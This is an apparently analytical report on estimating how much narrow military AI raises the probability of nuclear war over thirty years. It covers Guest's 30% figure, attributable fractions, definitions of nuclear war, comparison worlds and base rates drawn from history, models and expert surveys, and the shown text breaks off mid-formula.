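# Estimating how much narrow AI adds to the risk of nuclear war over thirty years, and dividing the increase among its causes

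## The question, a first answer, and the nuclear background

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence used for bounded tasks, such as picking out objects in satellite images, watching for missile launches, suggesting targets and drafting reports. Militaries already use it. According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, narrow AI now has some part in the systems that control nuclear weapons, probably in supporting jobs such as maintenance and training. Its effect on the chance of nuclear war is hard to estimate, but one researcher has published a numerical estimate.

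In *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (2023), a blog post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Oliver Guest examined four pathways from the use of narrow AI to nuclear war. Guest thought nuclear war over the next 30 years was around 30% more likely than it would be if narrow AI had no effect through any of these pathways. Very roughly, Guest attributed 45% of the increase to AI weakening a state's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, 30% to handing launch decisions to AI, 20% to AI degrading the information leaders rely on, and 5% to lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. Guest assumed that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would not arrive.

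Guest describes the figures as "just a way of conveying my subjective views". They have no formal model behind them, and Guest warned that more rigorous research might change them significantly. The post was mainly meant to sketch research projects for others to take up. Guest did most of the reading for it in February and March 2022, wrote down the basic ideas that August, before ChatGPT came out, and made quick edits in May 2023 without catching up on the newest work. A reader of the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum also noticed that the post did not cite a directly relevant report by the RAND Corporation. The estimate is therefore an informed guess, but it is still worth checking because it gives a total, a comparison world and a split among causes, and a reader can examine the assumptions behind each.

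### Deterrence and the weapons behind it

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda estimate that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with about 4,012 deployed on missiles or with aircraft. About 2,100 to 2,200 of those were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

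The usual explanation of how such weapons prevent war is deterrence. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) defines deterrence as preventing an attack by ensuring that any aggressor would face unacceptable retaliation. This threat depends on enough weapons surviving an attack to carry it out. A state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack has a second-strike capability. If an enemy could destroy all of a state's weapons at once, the state would be unable to retaliate, and the enemy might be tempted to attack. Knowing this, the state would have a reason to fire first.

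Nuclear weapons survive a first strike by being hard to destroy or hard to find. Silos, the underground launchers for land-based missiles, are hardened to withstand attack, but an enemy knows where they are. The United States keeps 400 missiles deployed in silos, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Submarines depend on hiding, as do mobile launchers, which carry missiles by road or rail. The US government's 2010 review of its nuclear policy called submarines the "most survivable leg" of its forces, the other two being land-based missiles and bombers.

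*The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024) recounts how American hawks in the 1970s feared that Soviet missiles could land within about 1,000 feet of their targets, close enough to destroy a silo. Soviet archives later showed that the missiles still weren't accurate enough in 1991. American missiles did reach that accuracy, and Russia and China responded by putting a good part of their own on mobile launchers. The Pentagon planned to shuttle 200 missiles between 5,000 shelters so that the Soviets could not tell which shelters were full, but Nevada and Utah turned the plan down. The Pentagon then put 50 of the missiles into existing silos and adopted, as an "interim" measure, a posture of launching while under attack, which is still in force.

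A missile that cannot be hidden can still escape destruction if it is launched before the enemy's warheads land. But the warning may be false, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, distinguish two versions of this policy. Launch on warning allows leaders to consider firing when either satellites or radar report an attack. Launch under attack requires reports from both, which screens out more false alarms but leaves leaders less time. Many writers use "launch on warning" for both policies.

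There is little time in either case. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched one about half that. NTI, a nuclear security organisation, estimates that American commanders and the president together have at most 18 to 28 minutes. Barrett and colleagues allow for cases in which a submarine fires from so close that leaders have effectively no time.

The nuclear command, control and communications system, or NC3, has to work within those minutes. It includes the sensors, command posts, communication links, people and procedures that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. In the American system, satellites detect the heat of a missile launch and radars then track the missile in flight. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* explains that the system uses both because two independent sources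 that work on different physical principles make an assessment more credible. Officers pass their assessment to the president, who alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and the order then travels to the silos, submarines and bombers. Cortino and Murphy describe the governing requirement as "always/never". The system must always be able to carry out a president's order and must never allow a launch by accident or without presidential authority. Measures that help meet one part of this requirement can make the other part harder to meet.

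Barrett and colleagues name several ways nuclear war could begin. In a deliberate attack, a state decides to strike on the basis of accurate information. In an inadvertent attack, a state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. In an accidental or unauthorised attack, safeguards fail and a weapon launches or explodes without direction from leaders.

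The best-known near miss was of the inadvertent kind. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would attack with only five and knew that the system was new, so he did not report an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles (Messmer 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*).

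The labels don't cover every case. A leader who wrongly believes that the country's submarines can now be detected, and strikes before losing them, is acting on bad information but isn't responding to an imagined attack. *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), instead sorts cases into doctrinal, escalatory, unauthorised and accidental use.

### Four causal stories

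Guest attributes the largest share of the increase, 45%, to reduced second-strike capability. A state could use drones to gather far more sensor data than before, and software to search it, to find submarines or mobile launchers that used to be hidden. AI could also help its hackers disable the weapons where they are. Either side would then have a reason to strike first, even if leaders were mistaken in believing that their forces were exposed.

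Delegated launch authority is assigned 30% of the increase. A government worried that an attack would kill its leaders before they could respond lets an AI system decide on retaliation, or lets a single submarine or bomber launch on its own. The system then encounters a situation unlike anything in its training, misclassifies it as an attack and fires. In a milder variant, humans still formally make the decision but rely too much on a faulty system's advice.

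The third story, at 20%, is degraded information. AI helps someone hack an early-warning system so that it shows an attack that isn't happening, or fabricate video or audio that persuades leaders a war has begun. The culprit could be a terrorist group, or a third state that wants two others to fight.

Lethal autonomous weapons get the last 5%. A glitch could make conventionally armed machines kill many civilians, or two countries' machines could react to each other faster than commanders can step in. Either could escalate to nuclear war. Such weapons might also make one side so strong in conventional war that the weaker side falls back on its nuclear arsenal.

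All four stories describe ways AI could raise the risk. Messmer points out that AI could also lower it, for example by analysing warning data faster and so giving leaders longer to decide. Guest left such effects for a later project, so the 30% counts only the risk added by the harmful routes, without subtracting any reduction that helpful uses might bring.

### What "30% higher" means

The 30% is a ratio. Epidemiologists, who face the same problem with smoking and heart disease, call it a relative risk: the probability of an outcome with some factor present, divided by the probability without it. Write P₁ for the probability of nuclear war with the AI pathways operating and P₀ for the probability in the imagined world where they have no effect, the no-AI comparison. Guest's claim is then

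RR = P₁ / P₀ = 1.3

The 30% increase is relative, so if the probability of nuclear war over 30 years were 10% without AI, the total would be 13% rather than 40%. The 10% is only for easy arithmetic, since Guest gave no figure for the probability without AI. The same relative increase would add 0.6 percentage points if that probability were 2%, and 12 points if it were 40%.

A different question is how much of the total risk would vanish if the pathways did. That is the attributable fraction, which Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, defines as the difference between the overall risk and the risk without the factor, expressed as a share of the overall risk. Hildebrandt, Bender and colleagues (2006), in *Calculating confidence intervals for impact numbers*, give the version for a group in which everyone is exposed, and it fits a single world in which the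 AI pathways either operate or don't:

(P₁ − P₀) / P₁ = (RR − 1) / RR = 0.3 / 1.3 ≈ 23%

The 30% increase and the 23% share describe the same added risk, measured against different totals. In 1,000 copies of the world, each running for 30 years, 100 would have a nuclear war without the AI pathways and 130 would with them. The extra 30 wars are 30% of the original 100 and 23% of the 130.

The share of wars in which AI plays a part could be higher than 23%. Some of the other 100 worlds might also have a war that AI set off, where something else would have caused one later. Levine notes that in disease, too, the attributable fraction is usually much smaller than the share of cases in which the exposure had a causal role.

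We can now convert Guest's split into the same units. The percentage-point column depends on the illustrative 10%, but the last column would be the same for any starting probability.

| Pathway | Share of the increase | Points added to a 10% no-AI risk | Share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced second-strike capability | 45% | 1.35 | 10.4% |
| Delegated launch authority | 30% | 0.90 | 6.9% |
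| Degraded information | 20% | 0.60 | 4.6% |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 5% | 0.15 | 1.2% |
| All four | 100% | 3.00 | 23.1% |

### Who would use such a number

Funders are the most obvious users. In 2025 Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and the Carnegie Corporation set up a joint fund for reducing nuclear dangers. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* records nearly 500 applications to its first open call, from which the fund chose 12 projects and gave them $5.44 million in total. Such a fund has to decide whether AI deserves a large part of its nuclear budget, and then which AI problem to work on. Comparing nuclear war with pandemics or asteroids requires an absolute probability, which is one reason Barrett and colleagues give for estimating one. Choosing among AI projects requires knowing how much each cause adds to the risk, and having some idea of what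 a grant could change. On the figures in the table, a project that halved the risk from delegated launch would remove 0.45 of a point, while one that cut the second-strike risk by a tenth would remove only 0.135, even though the second-strike risk is larger. Levine objects to ranking causes by attributable fraction because the fraction doesn't show whether anyone has a way to remove the cause.

Military planners make far more expensive choices. The Congressional Research Service cites an official estimate of $946 billion for running and modernising US nuclear forces over ten years, including 12 new missile submarines. Those submarines are worth much less if AI can find them. Planners also have to decide how far to rely on silos and what AI to allow in NC3. For *Development of Risk-Informed Strategies* (2024), a National Academies committee asked US officials whether they use risk estimates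 for such decisions. According to an earlier National Academies volume, part of the difficulty is that standard risk methods work well where reliable statistics are plentiful, while nuclear war offers little direct evidence and involves opponents who adapt.

Arms-control officials need to know which promises are worth bargaining for. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, though Cortino and Murphy note that no legal framework binds nuclear-armed states to do so. Messmer proposes extending the agreement to all nuclear-armed states or, failing that, asking their leaders for unilateral declarations. If Guest's split were right, perfect compliance by every nuclear-armed state would remove at most about 7% of the total risk. It would probably remove less, because the person making the decision could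 still believe whatever the machine reports.

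## Deciding exactly what is being estimated

Guest's post for Rethink Priorities does not define "nuclear war". Readers of the 30% figure could picture anything from a single bomb on a military base to the destruction of fifty cities, and the right figure may differ between those cases. The comparison world, the word "narrow" and the 30-year period are also open to interpretation. Anyone making or checking such an estimate has to define all four before turning to the evidence about AI.

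### What counts as nuclear war

The lowest bar is any hostile nuclear detonation, which has the advantage that people could hardly dispute whether one had happened. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Their questions about detonations rely on the test-ban treaty organisation's monitoring network, which has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The question still needs a rule for warning shots. A 1997 survey that they cite counted only attacks on military or civilian targets. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked about Chinese nuclear testing and treated a demonstration that killed nobody as a test.

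The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked about the use of a nuclear weapon that kills more than 1,000 people in a single event. That threshold excludes warning shots and most strikes on ships or remote bases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* explains that the organisers avoided the phrase "nuclear war" because they didn't want to argue over which uses amount to a war, and because they wanted terrorist attacks to count. Counting terrorism may be a drawback for readers interested in war between states.

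Williams and colleagues set the threshold at 10 million deaths within five years, from one or more incidents, which is far more than the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki caused. They chose it because the ability to kill on that scale within minutes distinguishes nuclear weapons from others, and because they thought that people discuss how to prevent any use of the weapons more than how to prevent the worst cases. The measures that work best to prevent any use may not work best to prevent the worst cases.

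The XPT also included a question about the death of more than a tenth of humanity, which today means over 800 million people. That outcome matters most to anyone worried about the survival of civilisation. A war would have to involve a great many weapons aimed at cities, or cause a severe nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. The Forecasting Research Institute found deep disagreement about nuclear winter. Some forecasters thought that a small exchange between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, and others doubted that even a global war would. An estimate at this threshold therefore depends heavily on climate science unrelated to AI.

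AI's relative effect on risk may differ between thresholds. Imagine 1,000 worlds without the AI pathways. A hostile detonation occurs in 100 of them, and in 30 of those it leads to a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people. Suppose AI adds 20 worlds with a detonation. If it works mainly by making states fear for their arsenals, most of the new wars will be large, because a state that strikes first to disarm an enemy has to hit everything at once. If 15 of the 20 become catastrophes, AI has raised the risk of a detonation by 20% and the risk of a catastrophe by 50%. If AI works mainly through isolated mistakes, such as one submarine firing on its own, perhaps only 2 or 3 of the 20 become catastrophes, and the risk of a catastrophe rises by at most 10%. These numbers are invented, but if the real pattern is similar, a higher threshold would give second-strike capability a larger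 share in Guest's split.

The survey gives some idea of how far apart the outcomes are. Williams and colleagues asked participants how they would change their forecast of a catastrophe by 2045 if they knew that a detonation would occur by 2030. The median expert would leave it unchanged after an accident, triple it after a launch against an attack that wasn't happening, and quadruple it after a deliberate strike. Tripling the median expert's initial forecast of 5% gives only about 15%, so the typical expert apparently expects most mistaken launches to lead to fewer than 10 million deaths.

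The definition also has to cover launches by machines. If a submarine's software misreads sensor data and fires a nuclear weapon, the result could count as an accidental detonation in Barrett and colleagues' sense, which the survey adopts. The XPT excluded accidental detonations, so its wording might leave out launches decided entirely by a machine, which are the purest form of delegated launch. Guest attributes 30% of the increase to delegated launch. It is safer to count every detonation except tests, whether a person or a machine ordered it.

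### The world to compare with

The most obvious comparison is with a world that has no AI at all, which captures all of AI's effects, including those that don't involve weapons. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that competition over AI could make war between the United States and China more likely, by making each side unsure of the balance of power and afraid that it is shifting. A world without AI would lack that competition, but it would also lack a good part of the modern economy, and few people could say with confidence what it would look like.

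Freezing AI at today's level is easier to imagine and closer to a choice that governments could make. Comparing against a freeze shows how much risk further progress would add, but it leaves out whatever harm existing systems already do. The result also depends on the date chosen, because a freeze in 2023 would be very different from one in 2026. The estimator also needs to specify whether the freeze stops only the technology's development or also its spread through the armed forces, since militaries could spend decades installing existing software.

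Guest's no-AI comparison removes only the four pathways, so it still contains plenty of AI. This suits dividing an increase among causes, because the total includes only the risk that the pathways add. But the total also depends on which pathways are listed. If AI raises the risk by a fifth route, that extra risk is present in both worlds, and the ratio doesn't count it as part of the increase.

The current risk can also be compared with the risk under a particular policy. Williams and colleagues asked what would happen if the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China agreed on a way of assessing the risks of AI in NC3 and stopped using high-risk models there. The median expert thought this would multiply the probability of a catastrophe by 0.8, and the median superforecaster by 0.93. By these estimates, the current risk is about 25% or 8% higher than it would be with the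 agreement. Although the 25% is close to Guest's 30%, it covers only AI in NC3, in five of the nine nuclear-armed states, and only catastrophes that kill more than 10 million people. An expert who gave that answer and also worried about AI's effect on submarines would have to estimate a total increase well above Guest's.

Any of these comparisons can give a gross or a net figure. A gross increase counts only the ways AI raises the risk, while a net increase also subtracts the ways AI lowers it, for instance by giving leaders more time to check a warning. Suppose the risk over 30 years would be 10% without AI, harmful uses add 3 percentage points, and helpful uses take away 1. The gross increase is then 3 points and the net increase is 2, so the actual risk is 12%.

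- Against a world with no AI, the net ratio is 12/10, an increase of 20%.
- Against a world where only the harmful pathways are off, the helpful uses still operate and the risk is 9%. The ratio is 12/9, an increase of 33%.

Guest's wording matches the second calculation, which gives the gross increase. A funder looking for harms to prevent can use that figure, but a government deciding whether to put more AI into its forces needs the net figure from the first. It can't use the gross figure even as a rough substitute, because an estimator who lists only harmful pathways will find an increase whether or not AI is dangerous on balance. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) acknowledge this limit in their survey of AI's harms, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, saying that they did not aim to assess the net effect.

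### Narrow by design or by use

In early 2022, when Guest did most of the reading, military AI mostly meant systems built for one job. Rendall and colleagues still use "narrow" in that sense, for AI whose functions "remain restricted to specific domains". They contrast it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and note that a few writers think AGI is already here. Large language models fit this definition of "narrow" badly, because the same model can summarise intelligence reports, write code and translate messages. Militaries now use them for bounded tasks like these.

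"Narrow" is better defined by the task an AI is used for than by the type of system. A definition based on the system would exclude everything a language model does, because a language model isn't narrow. If an image classifier mistook a fishing boat for a submarine, the error would count toward the estimate, but the same error by a general-purpose model wouldn't, even though the commander who receives the report would face the same danger. Under a definition based on the task, both errors count. The condition about transformative AI still excludes scenarios in which AI has remade the world.

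Software agents are harder to classify because they are given a goal and work out for themselves how to reach it. Two of Guest's four pathways, second-strike and information, include AI-assisted hacking, which agents can now do, so excluding agents would remove a major part of both. A workable rule is to count an agent as narrow AI when a person has fixed its goal and limits. This would include an agent that breaks into one named network but not one that runs a war.

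Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen borrow a classification of AI by date instead of using the word "narrow" in their title. Near-term AI already exists or has a clear path to deployment, long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and mid-term AI falls in between. These labels work for a paper about the present, but the systems each one covers would change over 30 years, since much of what was mid-term in 2022 is in daily use now.

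Wehsener and colleagues defined their question concretely. They asked whether the United States or China would make an artificial neural network an essential component of its NC3 by the start of 2028, and they listed the tasks that count, including planning missile trajectories, choosing and ranking targets, cleaning noise out of signals and resisting jamming. They excluded wargames but included networks whose results an older system checked. This definition avoids the question of whether a network is "narrow", but it leaves out some uses, such as a language model that briefs a president on a crisis.

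### Thirty years without transformative AI

A 30-year horizon suits planners, whose submarines and missiles stay in service for decades, but it is very long for forecasters. Williams and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for forecasting skill comes from questions that look one to six months ahead, and Wehsener and colleagues kept mainly to a five-year horizon. Averaging over 30 years can also hide when the added risk occurs. An average increase of 30% might mean 30% in every year, or an increase that grows from almost nothing now to 60% at the end.

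Guest's estimate holds only if transformative AI doesn't arrive, and many forecasters now expect it soon. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, published the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues. They all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up progress at one company, Anthropic, by a factor of about 1.7.

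Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation later, with a median date of 2040, according to Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gives about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI Futures author, puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep improving AI research for long without more computer chips. Patel, who hosted the debate, expects superintelligence by 2030, according to his *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

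None of these forecasts is about transformative AI exactly as Guest uses the term, which describes an effect on the world. That effect could lag behind the capability. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' argument that new ideas still have to pass through procurement and production. But AI could also transform the world well before it automates everything. The forecasts are still good enough for a rough calculation.

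Suppose that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving in each year, given that it hasn't arrived already. If the median wait is m years, then

chance of 30 years without it = 2^(−30/m)

expected years before arrival, within the 30 = (1 − 2^(−30/m)) × m / ln 2

Erdil's date gives a median of about 14 years. A median of 3 years is close to Patel's view and later than the AI Futures forecast. The last two columns of the table start from the illustrative 10% risk without the pathways. Guest's 30% increase adds 3 percentage points to that risk over 30 years, and the columns count only the part of those 3 points that falls before arrival. One column spreads the 3 points evenly over the 30 years. The other starts the added risk at zero and increases it by the same amount each year.

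| Median wait | Chance of 30 years without transformative AI | Expected years before arrival | Points added before arrival, even risk | Points added before arrival, growing risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.1% | 4.3 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 14 years | 23% | 15.6 | 1.56 | 1.19 |
| It never arrives | 100% | 30 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The constant rate is a simplification. With a 14-year median, it implies about a 10% chance of arrival before 2029, half the probability Erdil assigns to AI surpassing every expert by then. A curve that fit Erdil's forecast better would put more probability on early arrival and have a longer tail.

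The table shows two different quantities. The risk that narrow AI adds *given* 30 years without transformative AI is 3 points in every row, because it describes only the worlds where that condition holds. The risk that narrow AI adds *before* transformative AI arrives falls to about half a point or less if transformative AI arrives soon. Guest estimated the first. A planner preparing for a possible stall in AI progress can use that estimate without adjustment, but the second quantity is more relevant to a funder dividing this year's money. Neither includes the risk of nuclear war after transformative AI arrives.

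Another problem with the first quantity is that if transformative AI hasn't come by the end of 2056, something may have held it back. A treaty between Washington and Beijing might have done so, which would suggest good relations and a low risk of war. Or a nuclear war might have destroyed the chip factories, in which case the condition would hold *because* of the war. Williams and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked about policies, so they told participants to count only a policy's effects and ignore what its adoption would reveal about the world. The same instruction helps here, but it is simpler to track the risk year by year and stop when transformative AI arrives.

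### A question that could be scored

Nobody will observe the comparison world, so no event can directly settle whether 30% was right, but a panel can judge after a war whether it would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues use panels for unclear cases, but they also rely on what governments admit. Under their rules, a detonation counts as deliberate if the responsible party doesn't publicly call it accidental or inadvertent. If a state fired on a machine's false alarm and kept quiet, the detonation would count as deliberate and the record would omit AI's part in the war.

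If a forecasting question counts only what becomes public, secrecy can reverse the ranking of two countries. One forecaster in Wehsener and colleagues' project gave a 60% chance that the United States would put a neural network into its NC3 and a 35% chance that the public would find out if it did, so the chance of a publicly confirmed "yes" was 21%. For China the figures were 70% and 15%, which give about 11%. The project's question allowed ten years for the facts to come out, and a question about the causes of a war needs at least as long.

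With a panel and a delay of that kind, forecasters can give two numbers: the probability of the war, and the part of it that the panel would trace to the pathways. If they answered 13% and 3 points, the remainder would be 10% and the ratio would be Guest's 1.3. A bar of 10 million deaths leaves out limited nuclear wars, but it keeps to the scale that most concerns funders and matches the largest expert survey. The question would then read:

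This report estimates two quantities. The first is the probability that nuclear detonations other than tests begin during the study period and kill more than 10 million people within five years. The period starts on 1 January 2027 and ends on 31 December 2056 or the date on which a panel named in advance judges transformative AI to have arrived, whichever is earlier. The second quantity is how much of that probability lies in cases where narrow AI was necessary for the detonations. A case counts if most of the panel, using evidence public ten years after the first detonation, concludes that no such detonations would have begun in the period if AI used for bounded tasks had had no effect through Guest's four pathways.

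## Setting the baseline probability of nuclear war

Guest's 30% is a multiplier, so an estimator needs a baseline to turn it into an amount of risk. The baseline is the probability of nuclear war over the period, leaving aside AI's contribution. It can come from the historical record, from a model of how a war would start, or from surveys of nuclear experts and skilled forecasters. Estimates for 30 years range from about 1% to nearly 50%, depending on the source and the kind of war.

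### The record since 1945

States have used nuclear weapons in one war, in August 1945, and in none since. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such a record into a probability. If an event happened in s of the past n years, the chance that it happens next year is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate above zero when the event has never happened. The 81 years from 1946 to 2026 contain no hostile use, so the chance for 2027 is 1/83, or about 1.2%. When s is zero, the same reasoning gives a formula for the next m years:

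chance of at least one use = m / (n + m + 1) = 30 / 112 ≈ 27%

Counting 1945 as well gives one event in 82 years and raises the estimate to 2.4% for next year and 46% over 30 years. Participants in the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, argued over what to count. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, most of those who named a base rate said zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years, and some left out the Second World War as an exception. One team found that the choice could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

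Some of those who started from zero used the "rule of three". If an event hasn't happened in n years, its annual rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Here that gives 3.7% a year, or 68% over 30 years, which is an upper limit rather than a best guess.

The rule of succession also starts by assuming that every annual rate of nuclear war from 0 to 100% is equally likely before accounting for the historical record. This is odd because it implies a 50% chance that nuclear war breaks out in more than half of all years. Statisticians often use a different starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 100%. It gives a probability of nuclear war over 30 years of about 15% instead of 27%.

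A bigger problem is that the rule gives nearly the same answer for anything that has never happened. It puts the chance of a nuclear war that kills 10 million people at about 27% too, and does the same for one that kills a tenth of humanity. Estimating severity therefore requires another source. In the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert's answers implied a 15–20% chance of more than 10 million deaths by 2045 if a mistaken or deliberate strike occurred by 2030. Multiplying 27% by that range gives roughly 4–5%, though most of the reduction comes from expert opinion rather than history.

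Survivorship bias further weakens the record as evidence. If the true rate were 3% a year, only about 85 of 1,000 worlds would get through 81 years without a nuclear war. If every such war killed everyone, only people in those 85 worlds would be left to estimate the rate, and they would all calculate 1.2%. This bias matters a lot for estimates of the risk of human extinction, but much less for estimates of the risk of a war that kills 10 million, because billions of people would survive to record it.

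The calculation also assigns the same risk to 1950, 1985 and 2027. Nine states have nuclear weapons now, up from one in 1946. *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us* (2025), an editorial in the Medical Journal of Australia, notes that six states are enlarging their arsenals and that governments have abandoned several arms-control treaties without replacing them. But some participants in the 2024 survey thought better safeguards had made a mistaken launch less likely. XPT forecasters disagreed about whether to spread the risk evenly across the years or put more of it in the near future.

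Close calls provide more data than wars do, but people disagree about how many there have been. Williams and colleagues gave their participants six published lists. The longest-running disagreement is about what counts as a close call. One list has 20 incidents between 1956 and 1995, or one every two years. The researcher Bruno Tertrais found only three cases since 1945 in which leaders very seriously considered using nuclear weapons, or one every 24 years. If one close call in 20 led to war, the first list would imply a 53% chance of war over 30 years and the second 6%. Nobody knows whether one in 20 is right, and the same fraction shouldn't apply to both lists, since Tertrais kept only the most dangerous cases. Some close calls may still be secret.

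### Models of how a war would start

A structured model breaks a war into steps or causes, assigns a probability to each, and combines them. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) includes an example. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, recruited 13 of its most successful forecasters in March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine. One forecaster set out a chain of events in which a clash kills more than 100 NATO troops, a member state invokes the alliance's mutual-defence clause, Russia detonates a nuclear weapon on NATO territory, and full-scale war follows. The group thought the probability of this sequence was well below 0.25% for the rest of the year.

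They considered a mistake or false alarm more likely. They counted at least two serious incidents in the previous 50 years, the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the launch of a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, so they took 4% a year as the base rate for such incidents. The risk of war then depends on what fraction of incidents would lead to it, and there is almost no historical evidence about that fraction. If one incident in ten led to war, the risk would be 0.4% a year. If one in a thousand did, it would be 0.004%.

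A participant in the 2024 survey built a simple model by adding up causes. It started with 0.05% a year for accidents and ordinary tensions. Terrorism added 0.02%, from a 2% chance that a group could finance a bomb and a 1% chance that it had the expertise. The participant then supposed that the nuclear states would have 38 new leaders over 20 years, each with a 4% chance of depression and, on top of that, a 1% chance of a breakdown that led to a launch:

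38 × 4% × 1% = 1.52%

The total came to 3.04%, and the participant concluded that leaders' mental health was by far the biggest danger. The participant made a small arithmetic error (the other two causes add up to 1.4% over 20 years, not 1.52%), but the guesses affect the result far more. If the chance of a breakdown were 0.1% instead of 1%, leaders' mental health would go from the largest cause to a minor one. The model also assumes that any launch or terrorist bomb would kill 10 million people.

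Models like these can leave out whole routes to war, and they can treat steps as independent when one crisis makes several of them more likely. Williams and colleagues add that computational models work well for epidemics and the climate but less well for the political and human factors behind a nuclear decision. Models are still useful for seeing what an estimate depends on, but the totals they produce still depend mostly on guessed inputs.

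### Asking experts and forecasters

The largest survey of expert opinion is Williams and colleagues' 2024 study for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which works on reducing nuclear risk. To qualify as experts, participants needed five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. The team emailed 514 people and, to get a mix of views, asked prospective participants to nominate two people who would largely agree with them and two who would largely disagree. Between March and May, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters completed the first questionnaire. A second followed in the summer, and the median participant spent nine hours on the two combined.

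The median expert put the chance of more than 10 million deaths by 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. A separate sample of 401 members of the public had a median of 10%.

Forecasts varied widely around the medians. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%. Williams and colleagues chose the median because a few extreme answers can't move it much. These quartiles imply that the experts' mean was at least 6%, and it was probably well above that, because the standard deviation was 18.4 percentage points. Someone who takes the high forecasts seriously might reasonably prefer the mean.

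Participants with low forecasts argued that nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, that deterrence is strong, and that many cities would have to be destroyed to kill 10 million people. Those with high forecasts worried about conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the collapse of arms control. These arguments don't settle which forecasts are right. People who fear nuclear war may be more likely to study it professionally, which would raise the experts' estimate, and superforecasters' accuracy on short-range questions may not extend to forecasts for 2045.

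The sample also has gaps. A quarter of the experts were born in the United States and 15% in Pakistan, but only three experts were born in South Korea and one in China. Most worked at universities or think tanks, and few came from governments or armed forces. Participants thought the risk was spread fairly evenly over five rivalries, including those between China and the United States and on the Korean peninsula, but the sample included few people with local knowledge of China or Korea.

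Williams and colleagues also collected results from earlier surveys:

- In 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later popularised the term "superforecaster", asked 11 nuclear experts about the use of nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years. Their median was 29%. A group of 23 non-experts said 30%.
- In 2005 a survey for the US senator Richard Lugar asked 79 security experts about a nuclear attack. The median was 10% for the next five years and 20% for the next ten.
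- In 2015 the Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21), a think tank, asked 50 experts about a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War. Williams and colleagues give two figures for it, 5% over 25 years in their text and 6.8% by 2030 in their table.
- In the 2022 XPT, the median nuclear expert gave a 3.4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 1.83%.

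Two more recent publications repeat older forecasts. In October 2026 a Lancet Commission on threats to health warned that nuclear war leading to global famine carries a "non-zero" risk of human extinction this century. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the commission took its odds from the XPT, so they date from 2022. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a notice for a Harvard seminar, describes an article whose medians of 5% and 1% are the results of the 2024 survey. Treating either publication as independent support would count the same people's forecasts twice. Forecasting platforms can supply more recent numbers, because their users can revise forecasts as the news changes, but an estimator should record the date and exact question of each forecast.

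### Putting the forecasts on the same 30 years

These surveys cover periods from five to 50 years. To compare them, convert each forecast into an annual hazard, the chance of the event in one year given that it hasn't happened yet. If P is the probability over T years and the hazard is constant, then

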